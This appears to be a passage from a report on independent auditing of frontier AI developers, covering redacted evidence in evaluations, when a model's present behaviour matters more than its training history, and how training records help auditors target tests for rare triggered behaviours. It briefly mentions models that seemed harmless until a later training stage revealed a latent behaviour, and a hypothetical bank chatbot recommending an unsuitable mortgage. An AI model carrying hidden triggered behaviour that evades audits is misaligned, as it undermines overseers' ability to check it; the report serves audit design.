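An evaluator who sees confidential evidence may be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

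That review was separate from the embedded arrangement, but the same conflict is likely whenever the evidence concerns training, because details that would let outsiders verify a recipe could also let competitors copy it. METR responded by describing the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgement. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly how restrictions affected its work at OpenAI.

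Readers then have to trust an evaluator whom the developer chose. The evaluator's findings are weaker evidence than a transcript that several independent auditors could check, but stronger than the developer's unsupported word. A trusted cluster could let different auditors repeat the same tests without taking the data out of the cluster.

### When present behaviour matters more

Verifying a developer's account of training may be unnecessary for many safety decisions. If a model gives dangerous instructions, the developer has to stop it from doing so, whether it learned them in pretraining or in later fine-tuning. Someone deciding whether to release the model mainly needs to know what it does and how well the safeguards work.

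*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators start with the monitoring of AI agents, security controls and model alignment. The origin of training data is not among these priorities. Investigators of a past incident often need recent records too. In a hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the investigators need to know which version was running, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it.

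This argument doesn't apply when the dispute is about how the model was trained. An author can't tell from a model's good behaviour whether the developer used their book, nor can a competitor tell whether the developer copied their model's answers.

It is also weaker when tests of present behaviour are unreliable. The models trained on documents about Ducky seemed harmless until a second stage of training, but an auditor who knew about the documents would have had a specific behaviour to look for.

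Choi and colleagues also argue that training records in general help auditors decide what to test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a dangerous behaviour. A test with 300 random prompts has about a 3% chance of finding it. Now suppose auditors find an unusual set of training documents in the records, and one prompt in 100 about their subject triggers the behaviour. A test with 300 prompts on that subject has about a 95% chance of finding it.
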